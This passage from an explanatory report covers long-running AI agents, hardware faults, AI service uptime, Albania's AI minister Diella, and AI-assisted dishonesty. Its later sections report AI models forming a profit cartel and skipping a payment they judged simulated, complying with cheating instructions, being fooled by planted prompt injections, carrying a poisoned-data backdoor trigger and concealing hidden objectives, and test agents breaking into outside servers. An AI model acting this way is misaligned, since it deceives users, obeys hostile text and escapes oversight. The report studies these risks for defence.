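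The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell these models to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance, although nobody ordered them to break the law. A model might also behave worse because it can identify the customers as simulated. In a slide from a talk by Petersson that AI Engineer (2026) published, Fable 5 reasons that it could skip a payment because customers are "part of the simulation anyway". The simulations are good evidence that capable models can organise a cartel when their only target is profit and a cartel increases it, but weaker evidence of how often the same models would do so in a real market.

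### What months of operation add

Short tests miss rare events. If an agent had a 1 in 200 chance each day of an episode like Claudius's belief that it was human, a one-week trial would catch one about 3 per cent of the time, and a year-long trial about 84 per cent. Longer trials also show whether a correction lasts. Claudius's promise to end discount codes would have counted as a success in a one-hour test. Customers also have time to find new ways to trick the agent. Long forged the minutes after her earlier trick had stopped working, and an examiner with a fixed list of questions would not have invented them.

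Nobody can rerun April at a real shop with a different model to see whether that model would have ordered fewer candles. Andon Labs has begun copying the state of its real businesses into simulations, which ZenML calls "digital clones", to test several models from the same starting point.

In early 2025, agents often stopped selling within a few simulated months, whereas the best ones in 2026 make money over a simulated year. Sonnet 3.7 tended to sell below cost, a problem that had mostly gone by the end of 2025. The newsroom trial used models several generations behind Opus 5, so its result may also be out of date. The high scores since then don't show that it is, because the customers in Vending-Bench 2 ask for refunds but don't spend hours trying to convince the agent that it is in Moscow.

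## Hardware faults and outages in round-the-clock computing

An AI agent that runs a shop for a year needs working computers throughout. A single chip will probably last that long, but large AI systems use thousands of chips, and one of them fails every few hours. Such a system can run continuously only if it keeps producing correct work while its parts fail, which depends more on how engineers arrange the parts than on how long each one lasts.

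### A failure every three hours

The best-known public record of such faults comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of the run, which used 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems caused 58.7 per cent of all unexpected stops.

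The individual chips were quite reliable. Together they ran for about 21 million hours and had some 246 problems, or one for every 86,000 hours, which is nearly ten years of constant use. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures as typical for a GPU. But one failure can halt all 16,384 chips, because each one computes part of the next adjustment to the weights and then waits for the others.

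Even so, Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other stops. The run also slowed by 1 or 2 per cent in the middle of the day, because the chips reduce their speed when they get hot. The heat affected only the speed of the calculations.

### How often to save the work

A training job recovers from a failure by going back to its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. It then repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work but increases the time spent saving.

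Suppose that a save takes δ minutes, that the job works for τ minutes between saves, and that failures come every *M* minutes on average. Saving adds δ/τ to the time the work takes. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys τ/2 minutes of work, which adds about τ/(2*M*). The total overhead is

*L*(τ) = δ/τ + τ/(2*M*)

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

−δ/τ² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so τ = √(2δ*M*)

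*SPARe* (2026) credits the rule to papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. For Llama 3, *M* was about 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work each add about 5 per cent. Saving every five minutes would add 21 per cent in total, and saving every hour would add 18 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the chips are idle during a save. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing checkpoints in the background while training continues. If this cuts the pause to five seconds, the formula gives a checkpoint every five and a half minutes and an overhead of only 3 per cent.

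A ten-minute restart after every failure would add another 5 per cent to the length of the Llama 3 run. The best interval would hardly change, rising to about 21 minutes under a version of the rule that includes restart time.

### Clusters of 100,000 chips

If each chip fails as often as before, a job with six times as many chips stops six times as often. At Llama 3's failure rate, the interval for 100,000 chips would be

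3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 30 minutes

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints falls to about eight minutes, and saving checkpoints and repeating lost work make the job about a quarter longer. If each restart takes ten minutes, restarts add at least another third.

Estimating the time between failures from GPU count works only between similar clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Scaled to 16,384 GPUs, that would be half an hour, but Llama 3's training run of that size averaged three hours.

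Later reports show better hardware management but also the difficulty of running larger systems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, with eight GPUs to a server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, achieved 97 per cent useful training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

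Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. They call this figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the failure rate of their own smaller job would imply about 50 minutes. Restarting at this size took up to ten minutes, partly because the GPUs took more than three minutes to reconnect. A ten-minute restart would leave eight useful minutes out of every 18, or 44 per cent.

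Their solution is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of several thousand GPUs that each hold the whole model and train on different data. When a chip fails, only its replica stops. That replica then copies the current weights from the others, contributes nothing to one step, and rejoins. In a trial on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three, which they calculate raises useful training time to 80 per cent. They found no significant harm to the finished model, but tested that on only 256 GPUs.

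### Why serving a model is different

Once a model is trained, its developer serves it, which means running it for users. Large models still need several chips. Anthropic says in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it divides its models across tens of chips or more. But each group of chips handles its own requests and doesn't wait for the other groups.

Suppose a company serves a model on 16,384 chips, in 512 groups of 32, and the chips fail as often as those used to train Llama 3. A failure still occurs about every three hours, but it takes only one group offline, or 0.2 per cent of the service's capacity. Each group runs for an average of 66 days between failures.

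Recovery is also simpler because there is no training progress to lose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a restart time of less than a minute for a text-generating server. Meanwhile, the harness can send the agent's text to another group, which continues from where the text ends.

An agent can still lose track of what it has done outside the computer. If a shop's agent orders 200 candles and the server fails before the harness records the order, the next instance may order 200 more. Engineers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number, so the supplier's system rejects the duplicate.

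### Measured availability in 2026

Chip failures alone should therefore cause users little trouble, but AI services go down more often than ordinary cloud services. The table uses availability figures from the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), along with figures from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. An API is the connection through which other software, including many agents, uses a model.

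| Period of about 90 days ending | Service | Availability | Equivalent downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | ChatGPT | 99.91% | 2 hours |
| March | OpenAI APIs | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| Late April | Claude API | 99.05% | 20 hours |
| 10 June | Claude website and apps | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| 10 June | Claude API | 99.17% | 18 hours |
| 26 August | Claude website and apps | 99.36% | 14 hours |
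| 26 August | Claude API | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| Early September | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| Early September | OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1 hour 18 minutes |

The companies measure their own uptime, and OpenAI warns that its figures average across models, subscriptions and types of error, so a particular customer's uptime may differ. According to Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*, the three largest cloud providers averaged about 99.97 per cent uptime in 2024. At its August rate, the Claude API was unavailable about 18 times as much. OpenAI's Venkat Venkataramani told Runtime that rapid growth was the biggest challenge, and that GPUs often lack error correction that engineers take for granted in ordinary processors.

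An independent count also shows more disruption. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports the number of days when complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times its usual daily number. Four leading apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them Claude's. Complaints also rise when a service gains users, so the count probably exaggerates the decline in reliability.

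Most of the few causes that companies have disclosed are not broken chips. OpenAI attributed its 3 September outage to a routing error, according to International Business Times Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that the first of Claude's two outages on 13 November was a login fault. A fault in a shared login or routing system can cut users off from thousands of working chips. During the second outage, Anthropic (2026) warned that scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that its system had skipped some of them. Such a delay or skipped task could make a shop miss its daily order, even if its agent worked perfectly before and after the outage.

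Using two providers protects against outages less than one might expect. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, their September figures would put both down at once for only about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, their incidents overlapped for 78 minutes, although some requests probably still got through. xAI's Grok also had an incident that day. Notebookcheck found no documented evidence for the popular explanation that a Microsoft data centre used by all three had failed.

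All these services are still available far more of the time than any one employee, since someone with a 40-hour job works only 24 per cent of the week. A fairer comparison is with a hospital ward or a telephone exchange, where staff and equipment take over from one another. By that standard, the services of 2026 run nearly all the time but still stop for hours in a typical quarter. Operators also sometimes shut AI systems down for maintenance or safety.

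### Chips that give wrong answers

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong value without any alarm, which makes the fault harder to notice than a server crash. In 2021 Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced missing files to a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and did not write it. The same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. One core made the same error when encrypting and decrypting data, so the data looked fine until another machine tried to read them.

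Defects that silently corrupt data may appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads, so a chip can pass a test and fail later. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to the same problem.

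The damage from a flipped bit depends partly on its position in the number. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which is a power of two. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulated intermittent faults and found that even a fault that started in one place could seriously disrupt training. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some large errors fade as training continues while smaller ones can bias every later update.

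Ma and colleagues studied real faults instead of simulated ones by running the same training on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. In the first experiment, 12 of the 15 made errors. The worst got about 3 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while most of the others made errors far less often. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

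In a single training step, the hardware errors changed the adjustment to the weights by at most about 5 per cent. During longer pretraining runs, the model's average error stayed close to normal, but its weights drifted away from those on the healthy server. When Ma and colleagues trained existing models further, most performed about as well as they did on healthy hardware. On some servers, though, the model's error suddenly jumped, and in some cases the weights were ruined.

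A corrupted value in training can become part of the model and pass to every copy, while a faulty chip that serves a model affects only the requests its group of chips handles.

### How engineers find silent errors

The detection method that takes the least computing is to watch the training run's overall error and the size of its updates. ByteDance's system raises an alarm when either grows fivefold, but as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* notes, the fault has already affected training by then. This method would also miss the slow drift that Ma and colleagues found.

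Cloud companies also test machines between jobs, for example with a small training run with known correct results. They cannot run these tests while a customer is using the machine, and some of the faulty servers in the study by Ma and colleagues were healthy when they entered service.

Salpekar and colleagues turn off the optimisations that make results vary slightly from run to run, then repeat identical training on many servers. Every healthy server should produce the same checkpoint, so a checkpoint that differs reveals a fault. They developed the method after silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which they eventually traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Finding the cause of such errors took several hours to several days.

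Other defences check calculations as they happen. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a program can check the answer by calculating what each column should add up to, without repeating the whole multiplication. For two tables of 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion products and the check about a million. The check has to allow for rounding, so it can miss small errors. Running everything twice on different machines catches more errors but takes twice as much computing.

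### Three bugs that looked like tiredness

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers, and the complaints grew for weeks. Some people had far more trouble than others, and a request that failed once might work the next time. In its postmortem, Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs in the software that runs the model. Many people would call a colleague who behaved like this overworked, but Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

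The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the problem worse, and two days later it peaked at 16 per cent of requests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so those users tended to keep getting poor answers.

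On 25 August engineers introduced the second bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug affected the step that picks out the most probable tokens. Parts of the system worked with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable one was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the top tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending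 on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together.

The second and third bugs were data corruption in the broad sense, although software caused them and not a defective chip. None of the three bugs came from long hours of work, so resting the servers would not have helped. The model's weights had not deteriorated, and engineers restored its performance by correcting the routing and undoing the changes, mostly by mid-September.

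Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen Claude fail. The servers were still responding, so checking only for outages would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

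## Albania's AI minister and experiments with dishonest orders

Unlike a faulty chip's errors, an official's abuse of trust benefits somebody. Albania's government has proposed using a machine to help end such abuse in public purchasing. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI avatar called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Semafor reported that he said it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". A tender is a competition in which firms bid for a public contract. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes his reasons: "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests."

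### What Diella does

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella's formal title is minister of state for artificial intelligence, and EUISS (2025) describes its job as overseeing public procurement, but it has no ministry, staff or budget. When parliament approved the government on 18 September, members watched a recorded video in which the avatar promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

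It is unclear who answers for those decisions. Tirana Times reported that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella. El País reported that the government never named a specific person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

The question is still mostly theoretical. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders remained unclear a year after its appointment. The head of the public procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. DW also found no public evidence that Diella makes decisions on its own.

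Diella's established work is on the portal. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covers a November 2026 video message in which the government credited the system with more than three million interactions and over 160,000 documents. The message also introduced a new model of centralised purchasing for state institutions, though work on it was only beginning. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect documents for every bid.

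Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said that, contrary to the first plan, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

Diella's record therefore can't show whether an AI can run honest tenders, because there is no public evidence that it has run any.

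### The case against the agency's directors

In December 2025, three months after the appointment, Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime (SPAK) acted against AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* dates the arrest of AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, to 16 December. Tirana Times reported measures against eight people, including house arrest for Karçanaj and her deputy, Hava Delibashi.

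Prosecutors allege that senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) takes these details from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

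The two officials are accused of violating the equality of bidders and belonging to a structured criminal group. As of August 2026 prosecutors had charged them but had not indicted anyone. The High Court had replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a duty to report to the authorities twice a month, and she could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (3 November). She reported again on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). She no longer directs the agency and remains under investigation.

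None of the suspect tenders concerned Diella's development, and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for wrongdoing. A story that Diella had been arrested for taking a cryptocurrency bribe was satire from the Croatian site NewsBar, as Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* explains.

### What remains when the official wants no money

A machine gains nothing from a bribe and has no family to threaten. Where clerks expect bribes for issuing permits, having software issue them removes the opportunity. MIR Online notes that e-Albania was meant to reduce corruption in this way, by cutting face-to-face contact with officials.

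The American economist Robert Klitgaard summarised the other causes in his book *Controlling Corruption* (1988):

corruption = monopoly + discretion − accountability

The formula is shorthand for the idea that corruption is likely where one body controls something people need, can choose who gets it, and doesn't have to answer for the choice. It leaves out motives such as an official's desire for money, so replacing a greedy official with an indifferent machine still leaves all three conditions to address.

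Discretion may move to whoever sets the criteria. Suppose a ministry wants to buy computers and a machine scores two bids on price and experience. The lower price gets 100 points and the higher price gets proportionally fewer.

| Firm | Price | Points for price | Points for experience | Total if price counts 80% | Total if price counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500,000 | 100 | 40 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
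| B | €600,000 | 83.3 | 100 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

The machine does the sum correctly both times. An official who wants firm B to win only has to reduce the weight of price from 80 to 70 per cent before the tender opens, which costs the public €100,000. Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave* reports that prosecutors believe something similar happened at AKSHI, where Karçanaj and Delibashi allegedly helped to favour certain companies through unlawfully set criteria, which even a perfectly honest scorer would not have stopped.

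An official can also falsify the data without changing the criteria. Firm A's 40 points for experience depend on a record of past contracts that somebody has to enter. Whoever controls the system can also change its instructions, replace the model or overrule the result. Experts quoted in 24 Orë's *"Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* say such a system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check it.

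Centralizing tenders may increase monopoly power. If fifty institutions each run their own tenders, a dishonest official in one can rig only that institution's purchases. Anyone who controls a central system can influence purchases at all fifty, though auditors can also watch it more easily.

Accountability could improve a great deal, because software can record every bid, criterion and calculation. The manual checks Rama promised would help losing firms challenge a result. But a record is useful only if someone independent can read and act on it. The authorities suspended a deputy police chief in Tirana on suspicion of protecting the AKSHI network, so the people meant to enforce the rules may also need oversight.

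### Cheating through a machine

An official can also have an AI cheat for them. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, which *Nature* published in September 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total.

Most of the studies used a die-rolling task. A participant sees the result of a roll and reports it, and higher reported numbers earn more money. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six has cheated. In the first experiment, with 597 people, some participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and told it what to do in one of three ways:

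- They wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is a two, report a two".
- They chose the data that would train the machine, from records of honest players or of players who had cheated to different degrees.
- They set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The figure fell to about 75 per cent with explicit rules and to about 15 per cent with the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were similar.

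The dial let people cheat without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness creates moral distance, so people feel less responsible for the lie. In procurement, an official who would never type "give the contract to my cousin" might tell a system to prefer suppliers with a record of smooth cooperation, knowing that this describes the cousin's firm.

Other experiments let people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked human agents to. But when told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, human agents complied about 42 per cent of the time and the models about 93 per cent.

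The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which people earn money, declare their income and keep more of it if they declare less. Human agents carried out about 26 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions and machines about 61 per cent. In both tasks, machines were more than twice as likely to comply, even though they had nothing to gain from cheating.

Köbis and colleagues then added prohibitions to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, placed next to the user's request, had more effect than general appeals to ethics. Even that ban usually reduced the cheating without eliminating it, and an official who wants the machine to cheat is unlikely to add one.

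These experiments have two limits. A false die roll in a laboratory costs the experimenter a few cents, so a model that reports one might still refuse to forge a bid for a hospital contract. The models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed how they train models to handle harmful requests. The exact compliance rates may no longer hold for the models of late 2026. The dial's effect will probably last longer, because it depends on how people behave when they can leave the dishonest part unsaid.

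### Planted instructions

In those experiments, the machine's user gave the dishonest order. Outsiders can also manipulate a system, as customers did when they talked shop agents into discounts. A procurement system is especially exposed because it has to read bids from firms that want to win, and any of them might plant an instruction in its bid.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition that measured how often such injections work. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded in 8,648, or about 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants were trying to find weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary document would mislead an agent.

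An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, the figure for a hundred would have been about 99 per cent. The gap suggests that the model resisted some kinds of attempt almost every time and was much weaker against others. Limiting each bidder to one submission per tender would make repeated attempts matter less, but a firm that bids every month would still have many chances.

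Engineers can limit the damage even if a bidder can still fool the model. For example, engineers can let one instance read the bids without giving it the power to award contracts. Bidders can also fool or persuade human evaluators.

### Planted training data

Subversion can also happen before anyone uses the model. Much of a language model's training data comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

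In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this assumption. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included a small number of altered documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of every size they tested. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the altered documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

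The planted behaviour was deliberately harmless. The models produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally, so a test that didn't include the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

Making a model favour one company's bids across thousands of differently worded documents is much harder, and the study doesn't show that 250 training documents could do it. The models tested were also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and later training may weaken what an attacker has planted. But the study does show that a larger training set doesn't protect a model by itself. A government that relies on foreign companies' models, as Albania's does, would find it difficult to check the training data even if the agency in charge were honest.

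### Officials who can refuse

Human officials sometimes stop their superiors from abusing power. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. More often, an official asks for an order in writing, delays carrying it out, resigns or talks to a journalist.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Their argument has four steps:

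1. People who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, civil servants and engineers.
2. Those others can refuse, so a leader has to keep enough of them willing.
3. AI systems that can do their jobs would let a leader replace them.
4. If the replacements obey the leader, nobody whose help the leader needs is left to refuse.

The obedience in the fourth step could be open, with systems built to follow the head of a government or company. It could also be secret, if someone gave the systems a hidden loyalty that passed from one generation of models to the next. A small group might also gain an advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself. The argument applies only when AI is good enough to do these jobs, so progress towards human-level ability increases the danger.

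The same reasoning applies to a rigged tender. Suppose the fraud needs five people to comply, and each would do so 42 per cent of the time, like the human agents in the die-rolling task. If they decide independently, all five will comply about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.42⁵). On the same assumption, five machines that each comply 93 per cent of the time would all comply about 70 per cent of the time. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so the figure would probably be closer to 93 per cent.

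This comparison makes people look more reliable than they are, because corrupt leaders don't choose their accomplices at random. They promote loyal staff, pay them and frighten the rest. Human refusal is a real check on corruption, but it often fails where it is most needed. If the prosecutors are right about AKSHI, its director and her deputy took part in the fraud instead of stopping it, and a rival who objected was kidnapped.

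### Machines built to refuse

The main reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that developers can build AI systems that refuse to help with coups. The three accept much of this. They recommend training AI systems to obey the law and refuse such help, having independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

Anthropic adopted a similar idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic observes there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

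In some ways a machine is easier to trust with this role than a person. An auditor can give a model a thousand realistic chances to take part in fraud, see how often it accepts, change one detail at a time and run the whole test again after every update. Nobody can do that with a candidate for a civil service post. If the model reliably refuses, so will its copies, and no one can pressure them by threatening their families.

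Some evidence suggests that auditors can find hidden aims as well. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. The goal was artificial, and a developer trying to hide a loyalty might conceal it better. But the result suggests that an audit's success depends heavily on how much access the auditors get.

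Whether a model refuses dishonest orders also depends on who controls its weights. A leader can't quickly retrain a large staff of human officials, but someone with a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, or replace it with a more obedient one. Anthropic's constitution can't prevent a government from using a different model. Training a model to refuse therefore protects the public only if the leader can't secretly change or replace it. The law could, for example, require several institutions to approve every update and an outside auditor to confirm that the approved version is the one in use.

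The system also has to recognise which requests to refuse. A human clerk may notice over several years that the same firm always wins after a late change to the criteria. To an instance that receives only one request, changing a weight from 80 to 70 per cent does not look illegal, because there are often good reasons to give experience more weight. A model with access to records of past tenders could look for such patterns, but the officials under suspicion may control those records.

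An AI system that refused too many orders would also cause problems. A government with a lawful majority must be able to change procurement rules in ways an AI system considers unwise, and firms need a way to appeal when the system wrongly suspects them. Giving AI systems more freedom to act on their own judgement is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's servers without anyone ordering them to. It is safer for a system to refuse to take part and report the reason to an independent body than to try to stop the official by itself.

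For Albania, much depends on what outsiders can check. Under the arrangement Rama described in November, a losing bidder could read every page of a tender and might spot a missing document or a wrong total. An auditor trying to find out whether Gjoni favoured certain firms would also need its instructions, a record of every change to them, and permission to run it on test bids that differ only in the company's name.

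## How many copies could run, and what parallel agents have built

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger of replacing a civil service with obedient machines. This would take a very large number of copies. In January 2026 Amodei repeated his claim that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, and said that this matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. Fortune reports that he compared the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

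### From a training run to a workforce

Suppose that a training run takes 100 days and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the cluster's speed is

5 × 10²⁶ / 8,640,000 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose that this one has 2 trillion weights and uses 200 billion at a time. Each weight in use takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations. The cluster could then generate

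5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 145 million tokens a second

At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for 2.9 million instances.

Amodei also says that each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second, so 50 tokens a second is about 15 times as fast as speech. At 100 times the speed of speech, the same cluster could run only about 440,000 instances. The number also depends on the model's size. If the model used a trillion weights for each token, the cluster could run 580,000 instances at 50 tokens a second.

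Nobody knows how large a human-level model would have to be. Each instance in the example uses 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If a human-level instance needed the full 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster could run about 58,000 of them.

### Limits on memory and chip use

Chips usually do less useful arithmetic when generating text than when training a model. In training, the text is already known, so a chip can process many tokens at once, but an instance generating text has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory.

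In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that each chip in its own service generated about 1,850 tokens a second with a model that used 37 billion weights per token. That is about 14 per cent of the chip's maximum speed at 16-bit precision, whereas 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption for training. At DeepSeek's rate, the example cluster could run about a million instances instead of 2.9 million. DeepSeek's users each received only about 20 tokens a second, and their texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is short for an agent.

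Longer texts take more memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in an instance's context window so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If these results take 100 kilobytes per token, an agent with 100,000 tokens in its window needs 10 gigabytes to store them.

An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training since 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. If 64 chips share one copy of the 2 trillion weights, at one byte each, the weights take up 31 gigabytes on each chip, leaving 49 gigabytes, enough for almost five agents. The cluster in the example would have about 145,000 such chips, assuming that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and achieves 40 per cent of that in training. Its memory could hold about 700,000 agents.

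These agents would also run slightly slower than planned. A chip has to read nearly everything in its memory to generate one more token for each of its agents. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading its 80 gigabytes takes about 24 milliseconds, which limits each agent to about 42 tokens a second.

Operators can fit more agents on a cluster by moving an agent's stored results to cheaper memory while it waits for a tool, and by letting agents with the same instructions share part of what they store. A cluster ten times as large could also run ten times as many instances of the same model. Amodei's "millions" is therefore plausible for 2027 if the models that reach human level are not much larger than the one in the example.

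### Power per instance

With its share of the server, network and cooling, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The 145,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power per instance depends on which of the estimates above is right:

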